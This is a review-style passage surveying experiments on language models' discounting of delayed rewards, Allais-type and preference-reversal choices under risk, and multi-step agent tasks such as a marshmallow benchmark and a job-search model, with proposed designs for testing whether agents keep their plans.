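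*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* used much smaller sums. It gave 12 models a list of choices between an amount from 13 to 20 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the row where they would start choosing the later reward. xAI's Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer every time, while GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave widely varying answers. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, chose the later reward when told to be future-oriented, and tended to choose it when told to act as an AI.

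The most patient answer available in this study corresponds to a discount factor of 0.95 over three weeks. Compounded over a year, that factor leaves only 41% of a payment's value, so the list could not have measured rates as low as those in *EconEvals*. It also could not have detected present bias, because both payments were in the future.

### One model with two discount rates

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, a standard questionnaire from addiction research, with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They told each model that it was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. They then found the daily discount rate, k, that matched the most answers. It was 0.0025 for the 4B model and 0.0016 for the 8B model, compared with 0.013 for people in the original study. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about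 $93 today for the 4B model, $95 for the 8B model and $72 for the people in the original study.

The paper describes the models' rates as three to eight times lower than those of human controls. The threefold difference matches the 4B model's k when it played a heroin user in treatment. With the ordinary persona, the models' rates were five to eight times lower.

The study did not test the preference reversals that these values of k imply, because every question offered money today instead of comparing two future dates. An agent with k = 0.0025, for example, would take $100 now over $101 in a week, but would plan to wait for the $101 if both payments were pushed back by more than 300 days.

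Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested the same models by keeping the immediate sum and the delay from each question and varying the later sum to find where the model changed its answer. By this measure, the 4B model had an average k of 0.076, 30 times its questionnaire result and about six times the human one. At that rate, $100 in 30 days is worth about $30 today to the model.

Part of the gap comes from how each method handles odd answers. The questionnaire score is the k that fits most answers, and the rest count as misses. The average includes every switching point, and a few extreme ones raise it. The median k was 0.018, much closer to the human value. But the model did give those extreme answers, and they suggest that a single discount rate describes it poorly.

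Written reasoning made the 4B model less willing to wait. The researchers found a switching point for 26 of the 27 questions when the model answered without reasoning, but for only ten when it explained itself first, because it often kept choosing the immediate money even when the later sum was 20 times larger. For example, it took $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that money today is useful for immediate needs. Its average discount rate, k, still fell to 0.043, because questions without a switching point are left out of the average.

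The 8B model's switching points instead increased from eight to 12. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing switching point as a sign of extreme present bias, but it can also mean that the model always waits. When the 8B model played the heroin user and wrote out its reasoning, it agreed to wait in 22 of the 27 original questions. Fourteen of the 27 had no switching point, so it must have agreed to wait in at least nine of those. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, explaining that the delay might help with impulse control. The count of switching points therefore can't establish whether reasoning made the 8B model more patient.

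The paper attributes the 4B model's refusals to present bias. They could equally reflect extreme impatience, because a model that turns down $620 next week might also turn it down if both payments were delayed by a year.

### Choices with a deadline

The largest experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts named a time by which the money had to be useful. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The researchers varied the deadline, the amount, the format and the wording to get 960 prompts per model.

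Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the $20,000 essentially every time at those three deadlines. Most open models with four billion weights or fewer chose it less than half the time, and Qwen3-4B chose it only 24% of the time.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models used a rule of thumb, because the models took the $20,000 for every deadline under ten years and the larger sum from ten years on. But the larger sum arrives in year ten, so a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point. Changing the year in which the larger sum arrives would show which explanation is right. Either way, the test measures competence, because a model that picks money arriving too late has made a mistake rather than changed its preferences.

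The prompts without a deadline come closer to testing patience. Choosing $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months means accepting a return of about 18% a year. Claude Opus 4.7 made that choice 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 63%, and both always waited for $300,000. These choices fit the low discount rates in *EconEvals*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no comparable preference, choosing the later sum 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first.

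### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | Choice | Result | Could it detect present bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | 1,000 tokens in a month, or more later | GPT-4: about 120% to 220% a year | No, both rewards are in the future |
| Ross and colleagues | Up to $1,000 now, or $1,000 later | Steeper than people | Only from the shape of the curve |
| Erdem and Ashok | $100 now, or a later sum the model names | 0% to 10% for the first year | Only from the shape of the curve |
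| *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* | 13 to 20 cents in a week, or 20 cents in four weeks | Depends on model and prompt | No, both rewards are in the future |
| *EconEvals* | $100 now, or more later | 3.8% to 11.4% a year | Only from the shape of the curve |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | A small sum now, or a larger one later | With the ordinary persona, k per day of 0.0016 to 0.0025 by questionnaire score and 0.043 to 0.086 by average switching point | Only from the shape of the curve |

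Newer models are probably more patient with money. GPT-4's annual discount rate was above 100% in 2023, while none of the 16 models in *EconEvals* went above 12%. But the studies differ in so many other ways that the size of the change is uncertain.

The prompts differ in the role they give the model. GPT-4 played a survey participant, whereas the models in *EconEvals* chose for a user, which encourages answers like a financial adviser's. *EconEvals* also asked every model to explain its choice. In the experiment by Goli and Singh, explaining lowered GPT-4's rate, but it raised Qwen3-4B's, so researchers can't apply a standard correction.

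People discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and the studies use amounts from 20 cents to $500,000. If models have learned this pattern from human text, they will appear more impatient in a test with cents than in one with thousands of dollars.

The offers also limit which rates a study can find. *EconEvals* considered only rates up to 20% a year, so it could not have found a higher one. Goli and Singh offered up to 200%, and GPT-4 still usually refused. The choice of discounting formula makes studies with different delays harder to compare. A k of 0.0016 per day looks very patient over a month, when it means a premium of about 5%, but over a year the premium is 58%, several times what any model in *EconEvals* required.

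A test of stationarity requires offering the same two rewards at both near and distant dates, which none of the studies in the table did. *Sparks of Rationality* came closer, because its sooner reward was available today in some questions and only later in others. The larger rewards were around $25, $55 and $85, but most models, including several in reasoning mode, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the premium rose or the delay shortened. If a model responds so erratically to the premium, a difference between its near and distant choices is weak evidence of present bias.

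### Work and waiting instead of money

People show robust present bias when they schedule unpleasant work, as in Reddinger's experiment with counting tasks. They show little of it when they choose between payments, whose timing they can offset by borrowing or saving. A model that shows little present bias about money may therefore be no more consistent than people are.

Hypothetical survey questions can also exaggerate people's present bias. Across all the countries and models in Erdem and Ashok's data, the median answers were $200 for one year and $1,000 for ten. Together, these answers imply a β of 0.60, far more present bias than researchers usually find in experiments with money. The gap between models and countries may exist partly because people are worse than models at compound interest.

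Only a few experiments have used rewards other than money. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) had GPT-4 play a student who loves movies and has a report due in four or ten days. A theater shows a better movie each day, and the student misses that day's movie to write the report. GPT-4 chose which day to write it, answering ten times for each of three grade averages at both deadlines. With the four-day deadline, GPT-4 was more likely to choose the first day when the student had higher grades.

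The scenario is a good test for present bias. Suppose the four movies are worth 4, 6, 9 and 14 to the student. A consistent student writes the report on day one and misses only the movie worth 4. To a naive student with β = 0.6, losing 6 tomorrow feels like losing 3.6, which is less than losing 4 today, so the student decides to write the report tomorrow. The next day, losing 9 later feels like losing 5.4, which is less than losing 6 now, so the student delays again. The student delays once more on day three for the same reason and misses the best movie.

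GPT-4 chose the day in a single answer, so it never faced these daily decisions. The prompt also described grades as a measure of a student's commitment to academic work. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 predicts weaker students will procrastinate, not that it procrastinates itself. To test whether it does, a researcher would ask it for a plan on the first day and then ask each day whether to write the report now.

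*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait and get two. Each agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and was asked every simulated minute whether to eat or wait. It received one point for eating at any time and two for waiting until the end, which came after about 20 turns. Some agents could see what others had done.

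Over 19,200 runs, 75.9% of the agents waited to the end and 12.5% ate at the first opportunity. The odds of eating in a given minute were 66 times higher for agents prompted to play a child than for those prompted to play an adult, and agents whose personas craved sweets also ate sooner. When the researchers removed both age and cravings from the prompt, almost every agent waited. Requiring agents to question themselves before each decision raised the odds of eating by 42%.

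The remaining 11.6% of agents waited at least once and then ate. Present bias doesn't explain this apparent break from their plan. The reward for eating stays at one point while the two-point reward for waiting gets closer every minute, so an agent with constant β and δ that is willing to wait at the start should be even more willing later.

Chance could account for much of the eating by agents that had waited at first. If each of these agents had a 0.75% chance of eating on every later turn, about 13% of them would eat before the end, which matches the overall figure. The agents that could see others eating also had new information, although it did not affect their own reward. Manakina and colleagues did not ask the agents at the start how long they intended to wait, so we can't tell from their data how many changed a plan.

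## Questionnaire experiments with gambles

A 2023 workshop paper, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, tested GPT-3.5 on the Allais choices. The model's answers violated the independence axiom, as many people's do, but in the opposite direction. People tend to take more risk when no option is certain, whereas GPT-3.5 became more cautious.

With two prizes, an agent with this pattern prefers an 80% chance of $4,000 to a sure $3,000, but prefers a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000. Attraction to certainty can't explain this. A trader could still exploit the agent by charging it to switch to the $3,000 option before the first stage of the gamble and to switch back afterward. If delay affects choices the way risk does, the agent would also become more patient as a reward approached, which is the reverse of present bias.

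### Tests with well-known paradoxes

*Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* gave GPT-4 two versions of the Allais test, and it answered both consistently. The common-ratio version reduces both chances of winning by the same factor, as in the example with $3,000 and $4,000. The common-consequence version changes a prize that both gambles share. In Allais's own gambles, an 89% chance of $1 million becomes an 89% chance of nothing.

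It failed a test based on the Ellsberg paradox, which concerns unknown probabilities. In one form of the paradox, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second holds the two colors in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the first urn whether they are betting on red or on black. No belief about the second urn justifies both choices, because red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance of being drawn from it. GPT-4 passed this test too when the prompt included general principles of rational choice.

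Familiarity may have helped GPT-4 with the Allais choices, which many textbooks print along with an explanation of the mistake. But Ellsberg's bets are also textbook examples, so familiarity alone was not enough.

Some tests of attraction to certainty don't test the independence axiom. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) gave models fine-tuned to follow instructions a choice between two gambles, then replaced the one with the lower expected value with a certain payment of the same expected value. An agent can switch to the certain payment without violating the axiom, because a single risk-averse utility function can explain both choices. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of the money it wins prefers an 80% chance of $4,000 (expected utility 50.6) to a 50% chance of $6,000 (38.7), but prefers $3,000 for sure (54.8) to both.

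### Violation rates and chance

In 2025, Puutio and Do gave four tests to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek and a model they call GPT-Mini, collecting 1,600 completions. The models' average violation rates were 36% for independence, 34% for time consistency, 33% for framing and 32% for "sequential rationality". The framing test checks whether describing the options as gains or as losses changes the answer. Puutio and Do regard these rates as close to human laboratory results.

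Two of the tests are relevant to preferences that change between planning and acting. The first tested independence with Allais-type gambles. The second used hyperbolic discounting tasks, which test only stationarity when a model answers them in a single session.

The "sequential rationality" test counted cooperation in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperating in early rounds can encourage the other player to cooperate later, but the last round has no later rounds to influence, so a player who cares only about its own payoff should defect. A model's cooperation in that round may reflect a preference for fairness or for the other player's benefit. It may also have been the model's plan from the start, so it isn't evidence that the model's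 preferences changed.

Puutio and Do attribute the violations to next-token prediction because they found similar rates in all four models. But language models also learn from much of the same text, which could also explain the similarity. Chance alone would produce a 36% rate in a model that picks its favorite option about 76% of the time.

Chance can even produce violations that are mostly in one direction. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, explain how this happens in common-ratio tests. Suppose an agent has a fixed utility function and prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000. Multiplying both chances of winning by 0.25 also multiplies the difference in expected utility by 0.25. If the random variation in the agent's choices stays the same size, the agent will choose the option with lower expected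 utility more often in the second pair than in the first.

For example, an agent might choose the safer option 80% of the time in the first pair. Under the logistic formula, a standard model of random choice, the odds of 4 to 1 fall to about 1.4 to 1 in the second pair, so the agent chooses the safer option 59% of the time. Someone who asked each question once would see an Allais-type reversal in 33% of cases (0.8 × 0.41) and the opposite reversal in 12% (0.2 × 0.59). The agent's underlying preferences never change in this example, but present bias would produce a similar imbalance in questions about delay.

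If the agent instead prefers the riskier option, the opposite reversal is more common. A model that usually picks the gamble with the higher expected value, with some randomness, could therefore answer as GPT-3.5 did in 2023. This explanation works for common-ratio questions but not for Allais's original four gambles, because the difference in expected utility is the same in both of his pairs.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a "strong" test, which an agent fails only if it chooses the safer option more than half the time in one pair and less than half the time in the other. The agent above passes, because 80% and 59% are both majorities. Of 143 human experiments in an earlier survey, 78% had results consistent with the common-ratio effect by the usual standard. By the strong test, 41% showed the effect and 7% showed its reverse. In newer data from a wider range of gambles, the effect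 and its reverse each appear in only 10% of cases.

A language model is well suited to the strong test because a researcher can ask it each question hundreds of times in fresh sessions. Puutio and Do's average rates don't show whether any model would fail that test.

### An instruction to maximize money

*Sparks of Rationality* tested models on the four axioms behind expected utility theory. The score for the independence axiom was the share of cases in which a model's preference stayed the same after the researchers mixed both options with a third. Reasoning mode raised compliance with the axioms across model families and sizes. The paper concludes that using models without reasoning mode in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded", since they often fail basic requirements of rationality.

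The independence questions included an instruction to maximize monetary gain, because the test requires a known ranking of the options before they are mixed. But following this instruction also satisfies the axiom, so a model that does so and calculates correctly will pass, whatever it would have chosen otherwise. Part of the improvement with reasoning mode may therefore be better arithmetic.

The sample question is also easy to pass. One option is a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10, and the other is a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10. The first option is at least as good in every case. Even the agent that multiplies everything uncertain by 0.7 would choose it, and would also choose a certain $30 over a certain $20, so it would pass. The same agent would still show an Allais-type reversal with $3,000 and $4,000.

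Other experiments in the study left out the instruction. They offered a choice between a sure payment of $10 to $100 and a gamble with an expected value within 15% of that payment. In reasoning mode, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the gamble when its expected value exceeded the sure payment. The researchers also estimated how much weight the model gave to each probability and found a nearly linear relationship. An agent that weights each outcome by its stated probability has no special preference for certainty, so it can't show an Allais-type reversal. But the gambles in this choice task had winning chances of 30% to 70%, whereas Allais's first pair compares a certain payment with a gamble that has a 1% chance of paying nothing.

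The model's attitude to risk also depended on the prompt. When told to act afraid, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled. When told to act angry, it gambled more, even when the sure payment was worth more. Yet these prompts reduced the overall axiom score only modestly. An agent's choices could therefore be consistent with each other before an angry message enters its context, and again afterwards, while the message still causes it to abandon its earlier plan. This could happen even though the message contains no information about the gamble.

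Even a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show its preference. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote that it couldn't receive money and so should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

### Reasoning and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The pairs resembled classic ones but had different numbers, to reduce the chance that a model had memorized the answers. The researchers changed the order of the options, described outcomes as gains or losses, and varied whether the model had to explain its choice. They asked each version ten times.

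The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximizes expected value. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend not to maximize expected value.

Changing the order of the options barely affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. A website or another program may show an agent the same offers in a different order on different days, so someone who saw only the agent's choices could mistake this sensitivity to order for a change of preference.

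Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference. For example, a Qwen model trained for mathematics behaved much more like an expected-value maximizer than a version trained to follow instructions did. Prompting a conversational model to reason mathematically did not have the same effect. Its choices were often further from expected value than when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation.

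All the models moved away from expected value when they saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated probabilities. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, substantial for most open reasoning models, and very large for the conversational models. An agent that learns from its own records will often see information in this form. However, a short list is only a sample, so some caution about it is reasonable.

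### Choices on behalf of people with Allais-type preferences

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment with recent models that included both common-ratio and common-consequence questions. In the experiment, 267 people chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs and wrote instructions for an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's choices in 13 new pairs, using either the earlier choices or the written instructions. The experiment didn't test the models' own preferences.

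One set of questions used the same probabilities as the common-ratio example with $3,000 and $4,000. With those prizes, another question would offer $3,000 for sure or a gamble with a 20% chance of $4,000, a 75% chance of $3,000 and a 5% chance of nothing. Replacing the shared 75% chance of $3,000 with nothing gives the second pair of the common-ratio example, so three questions test both effects.

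In the first half of the experiment, a quarter of the people showed no reversal in either direction, and 23% showed three or four of a possible four. Claude predicted 74% of later choices from earlier ones and 71% from written instructions. Each extra reversal lowered its accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points when it predicted from choices and 4.1 when it predicted from instructions. GPT-5.4's overall results were similar.

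Claude's predictions from each person's past choices agreed 80% of the time with an expected utility model that the researchers fitted to that person. Claude was predicting someone else's choices, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude itself obeys the independence axiom. An agent that predicted its user's choices perfectly would reproduce the user's reversals, and a trader could then exploit it even if the underlying model chose consistently when making its own choices.

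### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

People can also be inconsistent when they choose between gambles and put a price on each. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes the usual experiment, which pairs a "P-bet", a high chance of a moderate prize, with a "$-bet", a low chance of a large one. For example, an 80% chance of $15 and a 40% chance of $30 are both worth $12 on average. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in the 1970s that people often choose the P-bet but set a higher selling price on the $-bet.

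A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested for this pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of this kind and eight pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. Each model answered at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, with three ways of presenting the gambles. For every combination, the model was asked ten times which gamble it preferred and ten times for the selling price of each gamble, each time in a separate stateless call, for a total of 25,920 calls.

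Let c be the share of choices that go to the P-bet, and v the probability that a randomly drawn price for the P-bet is higher than one for the $-bet, with half of any ties counted. The inconsistency rate is then:

c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v

If a model chooses the P-bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%. The first term covers choosing the P-bet while pricing the $-bet higher, and the second covers choosing the $-bet while pricing the P-bet higher.

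Even a consistent model would have a high disagreement rate if its choices and prices both varied randomly. The experiment therefore also used a lower bound on that rate, the difference between c and v. In the example this is 45%, the disagreement that would remain even if the choices and prices were matched as favorably as possible.

| Format with probabilities as decimals | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
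|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. The models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was clearly better, so they could compare gambles in general. Longer answers don't fully explain the improvement, because Gemini's visible answers became slightly shorter at the higher reasoning setting.

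The lower bound is too large for sampling error alone. If the true values of c and v were equal, estimates from samples of ten would differ by at most about 18 percentage points on average. But the bound could still have a harmless explanation. Suppose a model is indifferent between two bets with equal expected values and breaks ties by choosing the safer one. It prices both at $12 but always chooses the safer bet, so c is 1 and v is 0.5, and both the inconsistency rate and the lower bound are 50%.

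The experiment included pairs with nearly equal expected values and treated prices within 25 cents of each other as ties, which may explain some of the measured inconsistency. Prices might also vary more than choices do, even if both reflect a single ranking. Echenique and Tserenjigmid's approach would address both problems by counting only the pairs in which a model usually chooses the P-bet but usually prices the $-bet higher.

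A clear reversal of this kind could cost an agent money if it also bought gambles at its stated prices. Suppose it prices the $-bet at $12 and the P-bet at $10 but prefers the P-bet. A trader could sell it the $-bet for $12, exchange that for the P-bet at no charge, and buy the P-bet back for $10. The agent would lose $2 because it responds to some offers by choosing and to others by pricing, even if its preference between the bets never changed over time.

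An agent's buying and selling prices can conflict with each other. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B set lower selling prices than buying prices for the same objects, whereas people usually do the reverse. An agent that sells something for $4 and buys it back for $5 loses a dollar each time. The paper suggests that training models to be helpful may make them reluctant to ask for a high price.

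*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) extends this kind of check to any set of items a researcher can describe in words. It tests whether a single dollar value per item can explain a model's average answers, both about single items and about pairs of priced offers. A model can fail this test even if its rankings contain no cycles. For example, it might value A at $20 more than B, and B at $20 more than C, but A at $70 more than C.

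### Expected value as a rule

An agent that always maximizes expected value obeys the independence axiom, so the question is how widely models apply this rule.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) studied nine recent models and compared older and newer versions from seven model families. Newer models mostly gave more consistent answers, which Mikaelson and colleagues attribute to the models following expected value more often. When older models didn't follow expected value, most had still calculated it correctly but chose based on details of the scenario instead. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that ignored the scenario entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

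GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral toward risk when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid risk when the average was $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 24% at that level, so it would accept roughly $7.6 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. A single utility function can account for this caution, so it doesn't violate independence. But a model's behavior with small sums doesn't guarantee that it will be consistent with large ones.

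The models' choices also changed with the scenario. Claude Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of 13 realistic scenarios, including one about how many decisions an AI system could make without human review. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious about a teachers' pension fund. That caution may be sensible, because a bad return for a pension fund can have consequences that are not reflected in the stated percentages.

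Cautious choices were stable when the prompt stated a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing if a quantity fell too low, but less stable when a low outcome only meant less revenue or fewer trips. In some of the less stable scenarios, adding the goal of maximizing the quantity caused most of the change. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that without a clear rule, the model decides each time whether to maximize or be careful. Such an agent could easily make a plan and then not follow it.

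All the gambles in this study had two equally likely outcomes, so none tested for Allais-type reversals. Ge and colleagues' results show that a few gambles can establish little about how a model treats other probabilities. They fitted each model's choices with formulas that allowed for distorted probabilities. The best fit for GPT-5.1 gave small probabilities too much weight, while the best fit for Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, gave them too little. Both formulas matched the choices almost perfectly, but they would predict different choices in other gambles.

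Models that maximize expected value don't show Allais-type reversals, and recent reasoning models often maximize it when the sums are small and the prompt states the probabilities. The published tests don't establish whether the reversals return when these models choose some other way. A better test would put common-ratio pairs into realistic scenarios with large sums, leave out any instruction to maximize money, and repeat each question enough times to compare majority choices. Lists of past payoffs couldn't convey the certain $3,000 in the first pair, because even 100 such payments in a row don't guarantee the next one.

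## Experiments and field records in which one agent makes many choices

An agent can break a plan only if it has made one and later has to act on it. The questionnaires about delayed rewards and gambles did not test this, because the models answered the questions and had no later choices to make. A limited search found no published study, with suitable controls, in which a language model makes a plan and later has to act on it in a delay-of-gratification, saving or commitment task. The nearest evidence comes from studies of agents that made many choices in a row, which researchers mostly designed to measure something else.

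### How a direct test would work

A direct test has four parts:

1. The researcher gives an agent a task with many steps and asks for a plan. For example, at step 1 the agent states whether it will take $100 at step 10 or wait for $110 at step 11.
2. The agent works through steps 2 to 9, which contain nothing relevant to the choice.
3. At step 10, the researcher offers the same two payments and the agent chooses.
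4. A control agent does the same work, but nobody asks it for a plan. It first hears of the two payments at step 10.

Suppose 80 of 100 agents plan to wait, but only 60 do so at step 10. If 60 of 100 control agents, who never stated a plan, wait at step 10, stating a plan had no effect, and agents are less willing to wait at that step than their plans implied. If 80 control agents wait, being asked a second time probably changed some answers, perhaps because the model treated the repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong. If 40 control agents wait, stating a plan helped some agents stick to it, so the first group's results understate how strongly agents favor the immediate money.

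The work could also make agents impatient, for example by filling their input with urgent messages. To test for this, a second control group would do the same work and then plan for steps 20 and 21. If 80 of 100 still plan to wait, the work hasn't changed how agents plan, so the drop to 60 comes from the money being close. Chance can't easily explain such a drop, because random reversals in the two directions would cancel out.

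### Five explanations for a broken plan

An agent may depart from its plan for several reasons, and only one of them is a time-inconsistent preference.

| Explanation | What happens | How an experimenter could recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed preference | The agent knows its plan and has learned nothing new, but now prefers the other option | The agent still deviates when the plan is in view and nobody contacts it |
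| Forgotten plan | The plan has dropped out of the agent's input, or the agent overlooks it | Showing the plan again restores the planned choice |
| Persuasion | Someone argues for the other option without adding relevant facts | Deleting the message restores the planned choice |
| New information | The agent learns something that makes the other option better | Agents that know the fact from the start plan differently |
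| Planning error | The plan was impossible or rested on a miscalculation | Agents that receive the correct calculation plan differently |

These explanations can overlap. A customer who asks for a discount and mentions a cheaper competitor is both persuading the agent and informing it. Keeping to a plan is also ambiguous, because a resolute agent does so even when it would rather do something else.

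Experiments with people also check whether they will pay for commitment or flexibility, which could help with language model agents too. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) explains that people who expect to give in to temptation will pay to commit themselves in advance, while people who are unsure what they will need have a reason to pay for flexibility. Those who face temptation without realizing it are unlikely to pay for either.

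A researcher could make the same offers to a model at step 1. An agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 that foresaw its reversal would pay up to $7 to lock in the $110. A refusal would prove little, since a naive agent with the same β would also refuse. A purchase would also need to be interpreted cautiously, because models' training data contains a great deal of advice about committing to one's goals.

### Agents that wait for a while and then stop

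The closest experiment to a direct test is a larger version of the marshmallow task that Manakina and colleagues gave to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran the task 84,540 times with eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-3.1. The agent again got one marshmallow if it ate at any step, or two if it waited through all 20.

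Agents ate early in 14,025 runs, an average of 17.6% across the experimental conditions. In about a third of those runs, they ate at the first opportunity. The paper treats early eating as a failure to keep to a commitment, but the rules allowed agents to eat at any time, and nobody told them to wait. As in the earlier study, the agents never stated a plan, so an agent that ate at step 12 may never have meant to wait until the end.

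Present bias doesn't explain eating late any better here than in the earlier case. Neither does a constant penalty for each step of waiting, because the remaining penalty shrinks as the end approaches.

The agents' stated reasons for eating varied with when they ate. Of those that ate in the first few steps, 42.6% mentioned desire or craving, compared with 16% of those that ate in the last few. Among the late eaters, 42.4% weighed costs and benefits and 19.7% said they were tired or bored. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely reproducing how people write about self-control rather than running out of some mental resource. They also note that the task makes fatigue a more natural excuse after a long wait.

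Much of the behavior is also consistent with role-play. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child as for agents playing an adult, and 5.6 times as high for agents playing a senior. The odds for agents given no instructions about sweets were about a quarter of those for agents told to crave them. Agents playing a child mostly gave impulsive reasons, while those playing a senior mostly weighed pros and cons.

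Misunderstanding the rules accounted for only 1.6% of the stated reasons. Social influence also seems to have mattered little. Agents that could see what others had done ate about as often as isolated agents, though 5% of the early eaters among them cited the others' behavior as their reason. In the earlier study, by contrast, isolation had lowered the odds of eating by 22%. The numbers of early eaters in the two studies nearly match, so the studies may share their Gemini runs and should not count as independent evidence about that model.

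A random chance of about 0.7% of eating at each step after the first could again explain how many agents overall waited and then ate. It would not explain why Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505 tended to eat either early or late.

The paper also reports that agents contradicted themselves more often when their reasoning contained more words like "because", "if" and "but". The rate rose from 0.43% in the quarter of explanations with the fewest such words to 1.89% in the quarter with the most. But the researchers counted an explanation as contradictory if it contained statements in favor of both waiting and eating, which an agent that carefully weighs both options will often write. The correlation was also very weak (0.04) and covered only agents that ate early.

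The researchers could turn this task into a direct test by dropping the personas, asking each agent at the start whether it intends to wait until the end, and comparing its later choices with those of agents that never stated a plan.

### Patience in longer problems

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, inferred discount factors from a job search. In their scenario, an unemployed worker gets one job offer a day and can either accept it, which fixes the worker's wage for life, or collect a daily benefit and wait for the next offer. The worker also has a fixed chance of dying each day. Patient workers hold out for higher wages, so the lowest wage a model accepts indicates how patient it is.

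For example, suppose the benefit is $50, the worker can't die, and each offer is equally likely to be $100 or $200. Accepting $100 a day is worth $100/(1 − δ), where δ is the worker's daily discount factor. Refusing is worth $50 today plus δ times the expected value of tomorrow's offer, which is either $200 a day for life or the same choice again. The two are equal when δ = 0.5, so a worker who turns down $100 has a δ above 0.5, and a worker who accepts it has a lower one.

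The open-weight models in the study had average discount factors between about 0.2 and 0.8, which are very low for a daily decision. Even with δ = 0.8, a dollar due in a week is worth only 21 cents today.

Much of this apparent impatience may be planning error. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the unemployment benefit, which no level of patience can justify. A higher risk of death should make a worker less choosy, since there is less time to enjoy a better wage. But the lowest acceptable wage barely changed with this risk in seven of the eight models, and it rose in the eighth, OLMo 2. An estimate that assumes correct planning will attribute some of these mistakes to impatience.

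The wording of the problem changed the estimates considerably. When Cook and colleagues described it as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset, the estimated discount factor rose by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and fell by 0.52 for OLMo 2. In early trials, many models recognized the job search as a standard economics problem, so some of their answers may have come from textbooks.

Training a model to reason did not make its choices more coherent in this task. The researchers could find a matching discount factor in 700 of the 1,029 cases where plain Phi 4 had a clear lowest acceptable wage, but in only 273 of 618 such cases for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. Often no discount factor matched because the model's lowest acceptable wage was below the benefit.

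The study could not have detected a broken plan. It describes a search lasting many days, but the researchers appear to have put each offer to the model in a separate prompt. A naive worker with present bias would accept a wage today but plan to refuse the same wage tomorrow, because tomorrow's wage is not yet immediate. A researcher could test this by asking the model for the lowest wage it would accept today and the lowest it would accept tomorrow, then asking again the next day.

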